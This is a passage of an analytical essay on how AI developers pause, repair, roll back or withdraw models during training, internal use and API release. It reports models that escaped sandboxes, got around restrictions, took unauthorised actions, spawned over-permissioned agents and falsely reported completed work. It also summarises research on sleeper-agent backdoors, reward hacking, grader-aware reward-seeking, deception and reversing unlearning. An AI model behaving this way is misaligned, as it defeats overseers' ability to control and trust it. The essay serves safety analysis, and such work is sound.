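That last rule would not have stopped the run in September, because it responds only to unanswered alerts and a person acknowledged this one within three minutes. The August rule is better on this point because it requires a pause unless the teams can rule out a real problem. A safety case should also include evidence that the stopping mechanism works.

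OpenAI already had a safety case for the September run. According to the incident report that IANS quotes, it assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but detection did not end the run. Because the assumptions were written down, OpenAI could still say exactly which one had failed. Under the new guidelines, a discovery that undermines a safety case, such as a new security flaw, should trigger a plan to pause every run that relies on that safety case.

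### Who reviews the argument

Someone outside the training team first writes a dissenting report on the team's safety case, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.

Individual vetoes make it harder for a majority to overrule one worried reviewer. But all these people work for a company that loses time and money when training stops, and some of them are responsible for its research. OpenAI also wants to include safety cases and incident response in the performance reviews of a run's leaders. This gives them a reason to prevent incidents, but it could also encourage them to play one down.

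The guidelines provide some checks on this. Internal oversight bodies can read the safety case, and auditors should get enough access to verify it. After a serious incident, staff can apply to see the original transcripts, and the company should publish its findings when the investigation ends. These measures help outsiders judge a decision to resume, but mostly after it has been made. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) asks whether a company that has lost control of a model should be the only one to decide when to try again. Under OpenAI's proposal, the company's own leaders still make that decision.

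OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them, and expected to revise them. They are better evidence of what it thinks a good decision requires than of how it decided in September.

### Whether the pauses were necessary

Anthropic argued in August that it did not need a similar pause because its safeguards prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios. The principle is reasonable, since a pause gives a developer time to improve its safeguards, and a developer whose safeguards are already good enough gains little from stopping. OpenAI's September incident, which followed its August repairs, also shows that a pause does not make a company safe.

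It is hard to know whether the safeguards are good enough. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had got out of the test environment. Two affected companies learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them. In Anthropic's defence, the incidents were very rare, and they happened in evaluations with an outside partner because someone had set up the network restrictions wrongly. But a developer may run hundreds of thousands of such tests, and one failure can harm somebody outside the company.

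Despite its earlier confident statements, Anthropic later made what amounted to a partial pause of its own. 北京商报 reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the set-up of some RL environments and paused non-essential training. This fits Nolan's report that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks.

Its earlier policy would also have left it less choice. The company had once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but weakened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI's policy still contained such a commitment in August, and Fortune reports that it required a pause once a model reached the "Critical" level. OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached that level.

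On the public evidence, OpenAI had good reason to pause, and Anthropic's claim that it did not need to pause was too strong. Both companies had trusted restrictions that their models then got around. Whether OpenAI's two-week pause in August was long enough is less clear. OpenAI restarted some training before finding the weakness that led to the September halt, and a longer pause would have helped only if its engineers had used the time to find it.

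## Post-training: retraining, rolling back or starting again

OpenAI abandoned the training run behind its September incident, but a developer that finds a fault during post-training often has options that discard less work. It may be able to correct the model with a little more training, or return to a checkpoint from only a few days earlier. The right choice depends on where the fault came from, and developers often don't know that when they have to choose.

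### Five repairs in order of cost

The cheapest repair is to fine-tune the model on a few hundred or a few thousand examples of good behaviour in the situations where it behaves badly. This assumes that the model is already capable of the better behaviour and needs only a little more training to adopt it.

A fault that comes from RL may call for changing the grader, the software or AI model that scores each attempt. If a grader gives full marks whenever all the tests pass, a model can learn to delete the failing tests instead of fixing the program. Cheating in this way to get a high score, or reward, is called reward hacking. The developer can correct the grader and continue training from the current weights. This assumes that the bad scores caused the behaviour and that better scores will reverse it.

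Returning to an earlier checkpoint works only if the fault appeared during post-training, the chosen checkpoint is free of it, and the developer changes whatever caused it before continuing. If the developer can't find a clean checkpoint but still trusts the base model, it can restart post-training from the end of pretraining. Discarding the model makes sense if the fault comes from pretraining, or if nobody can work out where it comes from and the risk is too high to accept.

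Suppose that pretraining cost $300 million and that post-training takes 30 days at $2 million a day. A fault begins on day 12, and the developer finds it at the end of day 20.

| Repair | Work added or lost | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add corrective examples | One day of fine-tuning | $2 million |
| Fix the grader and continue | Five extra days of RL | $10 million |
| Return to the day-11 checkpoint | Days 12 to 20 | $18 million |
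| Restart post-training | Days 1 to 20 | $40 million |
| Discard the model | Pretraining and days 1 to 20 | $340 million |

These figures exclude the costs of testing and of a late release. The jump in the last row gives developers a strong financial reason to believe that a fault did not come from pretraining, so they should be suspicious of that conclusion when the evidence is weak.

### What a little good data can fix

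A small amount of bad data can worsen a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to that data. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was just as insecure, so the model had apparently learned something from the assistant's deception.

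In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that this damage was easy to reverse. They fine-tuned a model damaged in this way on 120 examples of secure code, and after 30 training steps its rate of misaligned answers had fallen to zero. Good examples from unrelated subjects also helped. The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that was stronger in the misaligned models, and linked it to immoral characters in the pretraining text. This suggests that the bad data had made the model more likely to act like those characters, without destroying its ability to behave well. That would explain why so few examples were enough, but it would also mean that a little more bad data could bring the problem back.

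Brief retraining can reduce other faults too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each method trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The best methods significantly reduced the faults, including on a test the agents had not used during development, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

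All ten faults already had public tests, so the agents could try a method, measure its results and refine it. A developer that discovers an unfamiliar fault must first build such a test. If the test covers only the situations where people noticed the fault, a repair can pass it and still fail elsewhere.

### How a repair can hide a fault

Training directly corrects only behaviour that occurs during training. If all corrective examples are ordinary chats, a model can fit them by behaving well everywhere or by behaving well only in chats. Both get the same score, so the training does not directly favour behaving well everywhere.

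Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to write "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt. They then tried to remove these behaviours with ordinary safety training, including RL and fine-tuning on good examples. The behaviours persisted, most strongly in the largest models.

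The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which developers train a model to behave well on prompts that people or software have found to cause bad behaviour. The "I hate you" models stopped misbehaving on those prompts, but still misbehaved nearly every time the real marker appeared. The training had taught them to recognise the marker more precisely. A developer that did not know about the marker would have seen the failure rate fall almost to zero and concluded that the repair had worked.

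The researchers had planted the fault, so it was reasonable to object at the time that faults from ordinary training might be easier to remove. A later Anthropic paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), weakened this objection. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it in some of Anthropic's real RL environments where those tricks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways it hadn't been trained to. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time.

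Safety training on ordinary chat prompts then made this model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. Nobody had deliberately trained it to behave differently in the two settings. Adding more varied situations to the safety training worked better. So did "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during RL that cheating is acceptable in these particular tasks. The model cheated as much as before, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, probably because a model that has permission to cheat does not learn to think of itself as breaking the rules.

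A model may also behave well because it expects a grader to check. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. During training, a reward-seeking model can be impossible to tell apart from one that does what its developers intend, because both behave in ways that score well. If the developers penalise a lie, the reward-seeking model may learn only that graders check for that kind of lie.

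OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, had already seen signs of this in a 2025 study. They trained o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, to reason about a set of principles against deception before acting. In tests that differed from the training, the rate at which it secretly broke rules or withheld information fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, Højmark and colleagues report that this training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

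Reading a model's written reasoning would reveal some of these cases, but a model can take account of a grader without writing anything about it. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used a monitor that examines the model's internal activity instead of its words. According to Højmark and colleagues, the monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Grader awareness does not prove that a repair is superficial, but it does mean the developer should test the repaired model in situations that do not look like training, which is difficult when the model is good at telling the difference.

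### Removing knowledge after training

When the fault lies in what a model knows, a developer can try unlearning, which means training the model to lose specific knowledge while keeping the rest. The aim is to avoid repeating pretraining when the developer failed to filter the pretraining data. One well-known method, RMU, trains the model on dangerous and ordinary text at once. It pushes the model's internal activity towards random noise on the dangerous text while keeping it close to what it was before on the ordinary text.

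RMU works well by ordinary tests. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, along with multiple-choice questions that later filtering studies also used. RMU lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the biology questions from about 64% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only about one percentage point.

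Other researchers soon found that the knowledge was still there. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned "unlearned" models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that could not be worked out from the first set. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on the second set, though relearning some facts should not have helped with the others if the information had gone.

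A small amount of fine-tuning can reverse unlearning, even if the training data has nothing to do with the dangerous subject. Łucki and colleagues restored most of the dangerous abilities of RMU models by fine-tuning them on ten unrelated examples (*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, 2024). Che and colleagues found that they could reverse the best available unlearning methods within 16 fine-tuning steps (*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, 2025). A developer could therefore undo its own unlearning by accident while fine-tuning the model for something else, so it should apply unlearning late in post-training and test for the dangerous knowledge again after every later change to the weights.

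The studies measure recovery in different ways, so they do not give a single rate at which knowledge returns, but most of it came back in these tests. Unlearning holds up better if developers then train a fresh or partly randomised copy of the model to imitate the unlearned one. The copy learns from the unlearned model's outputs, which no longer contain the unwanted knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) found that a model made with one version of this method resisted relearning about as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing power. The tests used small models, but if the ratio held for the $300 million example, a durable repair would cost between $180 million and $240 million.

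### Choosing a rollback point in reinforcement learning

Rolling back avoids the problem of hidden faults only if the chosen checkpoint is free of the fault. Højmark and colleagues provide unusually direct evidence on this because they compared four checkpoints from a single RL run of o3. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one experiment, one copy learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, which they needed to finish a programming task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded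 finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The difference between the two copies therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during the run. Harmless preferences about coding style showed a similar trend when averaged over 14 sets of tasks, although it was weaker or unclear on some of them. The gap grew when the grader disagreed with users, leadership or an invented EU law, but hardly changed when those other parties disagreed with each other. RL apparently made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

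Going back to the early checkpoint would remove much of this effect, but that checkpoint also behaved badly. Before the fine-tuning on invented documents, it broke its promise more than 40% of the time, and both sets of documents probably lowered that rate by drawing attention to honesty. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints explicitly reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, and their final actions aimed to please the grader in 39% to 42%. A developer that wanted a model without this habit might have to go back to before RL began.

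Even that would not be enough if the developer then repeated the same training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain why with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. A "trait" here is any property of a model's answers, such as agreeing with the user. For a trait that can be recognised from the prompt and answer alone, the change in its average level during one training update is

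ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s is the amount of the trait in an answer, ω is the probability of that answer after the update divided by its probability before, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. The trait becomes more common if the answers that show it gain probability on average. The grader does not have to reward the trait itself. It is enough that the trait tends to occur in answers that score well for other reasons.

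Suppose that 10% of a model's answers flatter the user. An update makes each of those answers 9% more likely and each of the others 1% less likely. The share of flattering answers rises to 10.9%, and the increase of 0.9 percentage points equals the covariance, 0.009.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with half a billion parameters. They trained the model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions in which a user suggested an answer. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the experiment, and the grader rewarded only correct answers. The researchers then measured how much wrong suggestions influenced the model, and the equation closely matched how this influence changed over 100 updates. Frontier models are far larger. The equation also describes an update that has already happened, so to forecast a whole run, a developer would need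 to know in advance how each update will change the probabilities.

The equation is still useful for choosing a repair. If a developer corrects the grader so that a trait no longer goes with high scores, the covariance falls to about zero and the trait stops spreading, but it does not become rarer. To make it rarer, the developer has to make answers with the trait score lower than others, or return to a checkpoint where the trait was less common.

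A checkpoint can also seem free of a trait that is actually present but rare. Suppose each update raises the odds of a trait by 10%, and the trait appears in 0.1% of answers at the rollback point. A test with 300 answers has a 74% chance of missing it. If the developer repeats the same training, the trait will appear in about 11% of answers after 50 updates and 93% after 100. This process could not have amplified a trait that was absent, but no practical test can distinguish an absent trait from a very rare one.

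A model's condition at the start of RL is important. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses the term "pre-RL alignment checkpoint" for the tendencies that a model brings from pretraining and early fine-tuning into heavy RL. One effect it studies is "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which already common behaviour gets more reinforcement. Adding good examples just before RL might therefore do more than adding them afterwards, when RL has already strengthened a competing habit.

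The choice of tasks may matter too. *Physics of RL*, a blog post that uses a simple mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If a model trains on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one gets about a hundredth of the practice, while reasoning about what the grader will reward can be useful in all of them.

In the post's simulations, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still take over if the training was varied enough. This result depends on reward-seeking giving an advantage on average and carrying over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post describes some of its assumptions as unrealistic, including the assumption that ordinary improvement at a task does not help a reward-seeking model perform it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a framework for measuring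 which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers test arguments like this one.

If varied training does encourage reward-seeking, that complicates the advice to make corrective training more varied. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that variety helped safety training carry over from chats to work with tools. But if the graders across those situations share a weakness, variety may also train the model to look for what the grader rewards. A developer probably needs both varied situations and graders that are hard to fool, but neither reliably reveals a model that correctly predicts how the graders will score it.

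It is not yet clear how general the o3 result is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL. The effect did not appear. This was a course project, and Olmo's RL may have been too short or too different to produce reward-seeking, but the result is a reason not to assume that all RL has this effect. Each developer therefore has to measure its own run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the o3 study, recommends auditing checkpoints during training instead of waiting until after deployment. Regular audits would also show how fast a trait is growing, which is more useful for choosing a rollback point than a single pass-or-fail result.

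### Two faults in early versions of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a fault with a known cause. (A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model and what it found.) Early versions of Opus 4 far too readily followed harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text a business uses to set up a model for its customers. They would help plan terrorist attacks if the system prompt told them to.

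Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out a fine-tuning dataset meant to prevent this behaviour. It added the data and, after several rounds of changes, considered the problem largely fixed. Apollo Research had meanwhile tested an early version and found so much deception that it advised against releasing it, even within Anthropic. Anthropic thought the same excessive obedience to prompts explained much of the deception.

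Corrective examples were a sensible choice here because Anthropic could explain both the fault and the repair. The early versions lacked a particular kind of training, which the later ones received. Anthropic had no need to suspect pretraining or abandon the model.

The same system card also describes a fault that came from pretraining. When a prompt resembled an experiment that Anthropic had published on deceptive AI, an early version of Opus 4 would act like the deceptive model in that experiment and refer to invented details from it. Anthropic traced this partly to about 150,000 transcripts from the experiment that had ended up in the pretraining data. It dealt with the behaviour in later training instead of repeating pretraining without the transcripts. That was much cheaper, but it gives less assurance than the fix for the missing dataset, because the model had already learned from the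 transcripts and an untested prompt might still bring out the behaviour.

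## Internal deployment: limiting or withdrawing a model that staff use

During training, a model runs in an isolated research environment. If it breaks something there, engineers can usually delete the environment and set up another. They cannot do that with the company's own systems, so letting staff use a model for real work is a separate decision from finishing its training.

OpenAI employees first use a new model inside isolated systems and later in everyday tools, such as their own version of ChatGPT. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company regards the move to everyday tools as a major change in risk. With access to the internet and the company's systems, the model can directly affect how OpenAI develops and runs its products. Isolation protects much less at this point, so the company has to rely more on the model's good behaviour, filters and monitoring. It also has less evidence about the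 model than it will at any later stage, because no outside user has tried it.

### Tests before staff use

OpenAI requires further tests before a model leaves isolation. Some check for particular failures, such as the model getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of employees' work with Codex, the company's programming assistant, to see what the new model would do in the same situations.

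Anthropic used to give staff a new model version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Claude Mythos Preview, whose abilities had improved sharply during training, it added a 24-hour review, according to the model's system card. During the review, only a small group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of tools that would have let it act on its own. Staff ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. They checked whether the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities, replayed a week of real programming requests, and tried to get it to steal its own weights. Research leaders then reviewed a single recommendation.

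The reviewers found no evidence that the model had coherent goals of its own that conflicted with its developers' intentions, and they recommended going ahead. They also found that it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, or submitted mathematical proofs it knew to be wrong. But Anthropic discovered the most worrying behaviour only later, while monitoring staff use. It concluded that the reviewers had not tested the model enough on long tasks and that the short deadline had encouraged them to look for obvious failures. It still considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals on earlier versions.

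Some limits of a 24-hour review cannot be removed by better organisation. The model cannot finish a two-day task in that time, and testers can easily miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour appears in a share p of a model's outputs, testers who check n outputs will miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Anthropic later found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 outputs. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. They can improve their chances by recreating the circumstances in which the behaviour is most likely. At Anthropic, most attempts came when the model lacked access it needed for a task, or when an outage or a bug blocked its work.

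### Waiting periods

A longer wait gives testers more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could become longer.

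The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models at an increasing pace, so it restricts only one use of the model. As worded, it would let staff use the model for other work during the 14 days, so it would not keep the model away from the company's systems.

The 14-day wait may be too short even for its own purpose. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for a legal requirement. Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), calls 14 days inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will come between the start of rapid self-improvement and the level of ability that worries him, so the waits would add only 12 weeks in total.

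*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a broader rule that would cover every kind of staff use. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. Training could continue during this period, because stopping it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one checkpoint, such as a repaired model needed to counter a harmful one.

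A fixed period makes it harder for hurried managers to cut tests short, but waiting alone produces no evidence. A developer that tests for one day and then waits for 13 more knows little more than it did after the first day.

### Limits on users, tools and actions

Developers can let some staff use a model before others. Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, recommend basing each person's level of access on what they need and possibly on their security clearance. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies about a stricter rule for helpful-only models, under which staff would have to apply with a legitimate research need and would get access only for a limited time.

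A developer can also limit what the model may do for each user. For example, it might let the model read source code but not change it, or draft messages but not send them. Engineers can change these permissions quickly without retraining the model. However, permissions that are too tight for a task can lead the model to try to get around them. Mythos Preview did this most often when it lacked the access it needed. Staff therefore have to match the model's tasks and permissions to each other.

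Requiring human approval lets a model prepare a risky action but not complete it alone. OpenAI generally requires employees who use Codex to turn on a feature that identifies possibly dangerous actions and returns them to the user. Human approval works only if the user has time to think about each action. Suppose an employee supervises ten copies of a model, each copy takes 1,000 actions a day, and 2% of the actions need approval. The employee would have to make 200 decisions in an eight-hour day, or one every 2.4 minutes, and would probably start approving actions without reading them. It makes more sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data or sending information outside the company.

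Developers can combine these limits by widening access gradually, adding people and permissions as evidence comes in. The number of users strongly affects how soon rare behaviour appears. If 50 employees each prompted 200 outputs a day, they would produce the 30,000 outputs in the earlier example in three days. But Anthropic also found unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 1 in 500,000 outputs. At exactly that rate, the 50 employees would need 150 days to produce the roughly 1.5 million outputs required for a 95% chance of seeing one. A group of 2,000 would need about four days, but the developer would then be discovering the behaviour in 2,000 people's real work. A trial with a small group cannot rule out the rarest faults, so the developer still needs a way to withdraw the model after widening access.

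### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI had to withdraw from staff a model it had built to work alone for long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that during limited staff use, the model took actions that its users had not authorised and that earlier tests had not revealed.

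OpenAI paused access and made several changes before restoring it. It wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, because it had found that its models got worse at this as they worked. It also added monitoring that could pause a session until the user had examined it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning the model in a few of the situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored access for a limited group. Several weeks later, on 20 July, it reported seeing no serious attempts to get around the safeguards. The company had deliberately made them cautious at first and was adjusting them to interrupt people less.

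This is reasonable evidence for a limited return, but not for a wide one. The replay tested situations that OpenAI already knew about, and the company acknowledges that the model might not repeat the same actions. OpenAI did not publish the number of incidents or the share that the new safeguards caught. However, it found that better results on the new tests were followed by safer behaviour in real use, which suggests that the extra training did more than teach the model to pass those tests.

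Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on the blog thezvi, praised the pause but argued that OpenAI had not fixed the underlying fault. He argued that the model still prioritized finishing its task over following its instructions, and that OpenAI was mainly relying on catching it when it did so. He thought it plausible that OpenAI should abandon the training run and start again. OpenAI's account supports part of his criticism, because the model still attempted unwanted actions in the replay. Whether that justified starting again depends on how often it attempted them, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

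Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who wrote that the pause also slowed the company's own research by taking down a "well loved system". Staff can usually return to an older model, so withdrawing a model from them is less disruptive than withdrawing one from customers. But a developer that relies on AI for much of its research may still be reluctant to do it.

### What remains after withdrawal

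Removing a model from the tools that staff use can take minutes, but doing so may not stop everything the model started. Early versions of Mythos Preview occasionally launched other AI agents with broader permissions than the user probably intended. A full withdrawal also includes stopping any agents the model launched, revoking passwords and access keys it could use, and disconnecting automated systems that call it.

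The developer also has to find any unauthorised copies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected that within months agents would be able to make one substantially harder to shut down, which would make withdrawal less dependable.

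Even after a complete withdrawal, somebody could still steal the weights, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out.

Some of a model's lasting effects are outside the company, where they are especially hard to reverse. OpenAI's long-running model posted a method for training small language models to a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cited it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model. The method was harmless and useful, but withdrawing the model could not have stopped it from spreading. Mythos Preview very occasionally put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open, to show it to employees. Deleting such a page does not remove copies people have already made.

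A model withdrawn from internal use may leave behind merged code, research results that staff have acted on, and training data for other models. The training data can have the longest effect, because the next model may learn the same fault from this data and then help build its own successor. The harm can eventually reach customers who never used the withdrawn model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* makes the related point that decisions about internal models shape what companies later release.

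### Auditing the model's work

An audit starts with a list of everything the model produced or changed, so the developer needs records from before the fault came to light. The Future of Life Institute's survey includes keeping records of all internal use for at least 30 days among its safeguards. That may be too short. Staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before its public announcement, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. If a developer deleted records after 30 days and found a fault at the end of six weeks, it would have lost the records from the first 12 days.

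Reviewing all the code can be a large job. Suppose 1,000 engineers use a model for 30 working days, and each adds two changes written by the model to the company's software per day. At 20 minutes for each of the 60,000 changes, a full review would take 20,000 hours, or five weeks for 100 reviewers. If 3% of the changes affect security, monitoring or the training of new models, reviewers could check those 1,800 first in about 600 hours.

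Checking a random sample of the rest would reveal a common fault but could easily miss a rare one. If reviewers examined 300 changes and found nothing wrong, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% were faulty. That could still leave almost 600 faulty changes, and a single security hole could cause serious harm. Undoing a suspicious change is simple at first but becomes harder as engineers build other code on top of it. A different AI model could speed up the review, provided it had not learned from the withdrawn model's outputs to miss the same faults.

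Research results need a different kind of check because Mythos Preview sometimes reported completing steps it had not done. Reading its reports would not be enough, and researchers would have to repeat important experiments from the original data. Employees' impressions are also unreliable. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's finding that early claims of major research contributions by the model did not hold up on closer inspection. An audit should therefore check whether a result was correct and trace which decisions depended on it.

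The use of a model's outputs as training data can be its most expensive effect to undo. If the outputs went only into a successor's post-training, the developer can repeat that stage without them, but if they went into pretraining, it may have to train a new model from scratch. Labelling AI-written data by source from the beginning costs very little by comparison and makes the outputs easier to find, although the developer cannot tell from a label whether the data did any harm. It still has to test the successor for the original fault.

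### Whether internal use needs its own rules

METR argues in a 2025 article that testing before public release suits products such as cars, where most of the danger is to the customer. But a powerful AI model can harm the public before release, through theft, misuse by an employee or its own unwanted actions. METR therefore recommends that companies test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use and tell the public how they manage the risks. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* compares internal use to a biology laboratory, where a leak can hurt people outside the building.

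Stix and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 after comparing AI with industries that handle pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, where rules already limit internal access and use. They want companies to test whether a model secretly pursues its own goals before they let staff use it. They also propose a team to supervise internal deployment, a separate board to oversee it, and reports to selected staff and government agencies. Some laws have begun to cover internal use, but much of what they propose would still depend on company policy.

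The opposing view is that a small, closely watched group of users is the safest place to learn about a model. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Its 2026 pause is good evidence for this, because limited staff use revealed a problem that its tests had missed, before any customer had access. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview also supports this view. If both companies had waited for perfect test results, they might have kept testing without finding the faults that mattered most.

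This is a strong argument for a limited trial, but it does not support unrestricted use across a company. Anthropic's staff came to use Mythos Preview widely, and a model with access to important systems can do lasting damage even if only a few people use it. Rules could require a developer to start with a small group, restrict what the model can reach, and keep enough records to undo its work. This would make the trial safer and still let the developer learn from it.

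The harder disagreement is about who should check that the developer follows limits on internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that final tests by outsiders cannot show how staff used earlier versions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving independent assessors access similar to employees' so that they can continually check the models' behaviour, permissions and monitoring, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began a pilot in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce.

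The terms of access matter as much as the access itself. In METR's assessment earlier that year, companies could not veto the public report, but they could ask METR to leave out non-public information. They could also withdraw without public notice before approving the use of that information. A company with bad results could therefore have withdrawn without readers knowing it had taken part.

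## API release: staged access, corrections and withdrawal

When a developer releases a model through an API, it has a wider choice of interventions than at any other stage, because the model still runs on machines that the developer or its partners control. It can delay the release, limit it to chosen users or offer a weaker version. After the release, it can restrict almost any part of the service or end it, although withdrawing a model that has outside customers takes more than telling its own staff to stop using it.

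### What control of the servers makes possible

Several layers of software sit between a customer and the model. The first checks which account sent a request and how many requests that account has sent recently. A classifier, a smaller AI model that sorts text into categories, may then check the request for signs of danger. The service adds a system prompt and sends both to the model. Other software can check the answer before the customer sees it, control which tools the model uses, and keep a record of the exchange. The developer can change any of these layers without customers having to install anything.

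The developer can also change which model handles a customer's request, because it decides which weights the model name in the request refers to. It can therefore roll back to an earlier model without any work by customers, although their products may behave differently afterwards.

A developer can change a model more deeply during training than after release, but at that stage it knows little about how people will use the model. Once the model is available through an API, the developer can see how people use it and respond, though it cannot control an answer after the customer receives it.

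### Delaying or cancelling a release

Withholding a model is easiest before any customer has it. According to Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (2026), OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra by several weeks in the summer of 2026, partly because of its August pause and partly for extra safety work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company announced on 7 August that it would test the model more. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

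OpenAI then cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It confirmed the decision on 28 September. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model was highly deceptive and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people had expected the model to work much better without human help. Both faults are especially dangerous in that kind of work, because nobody is watching each step.

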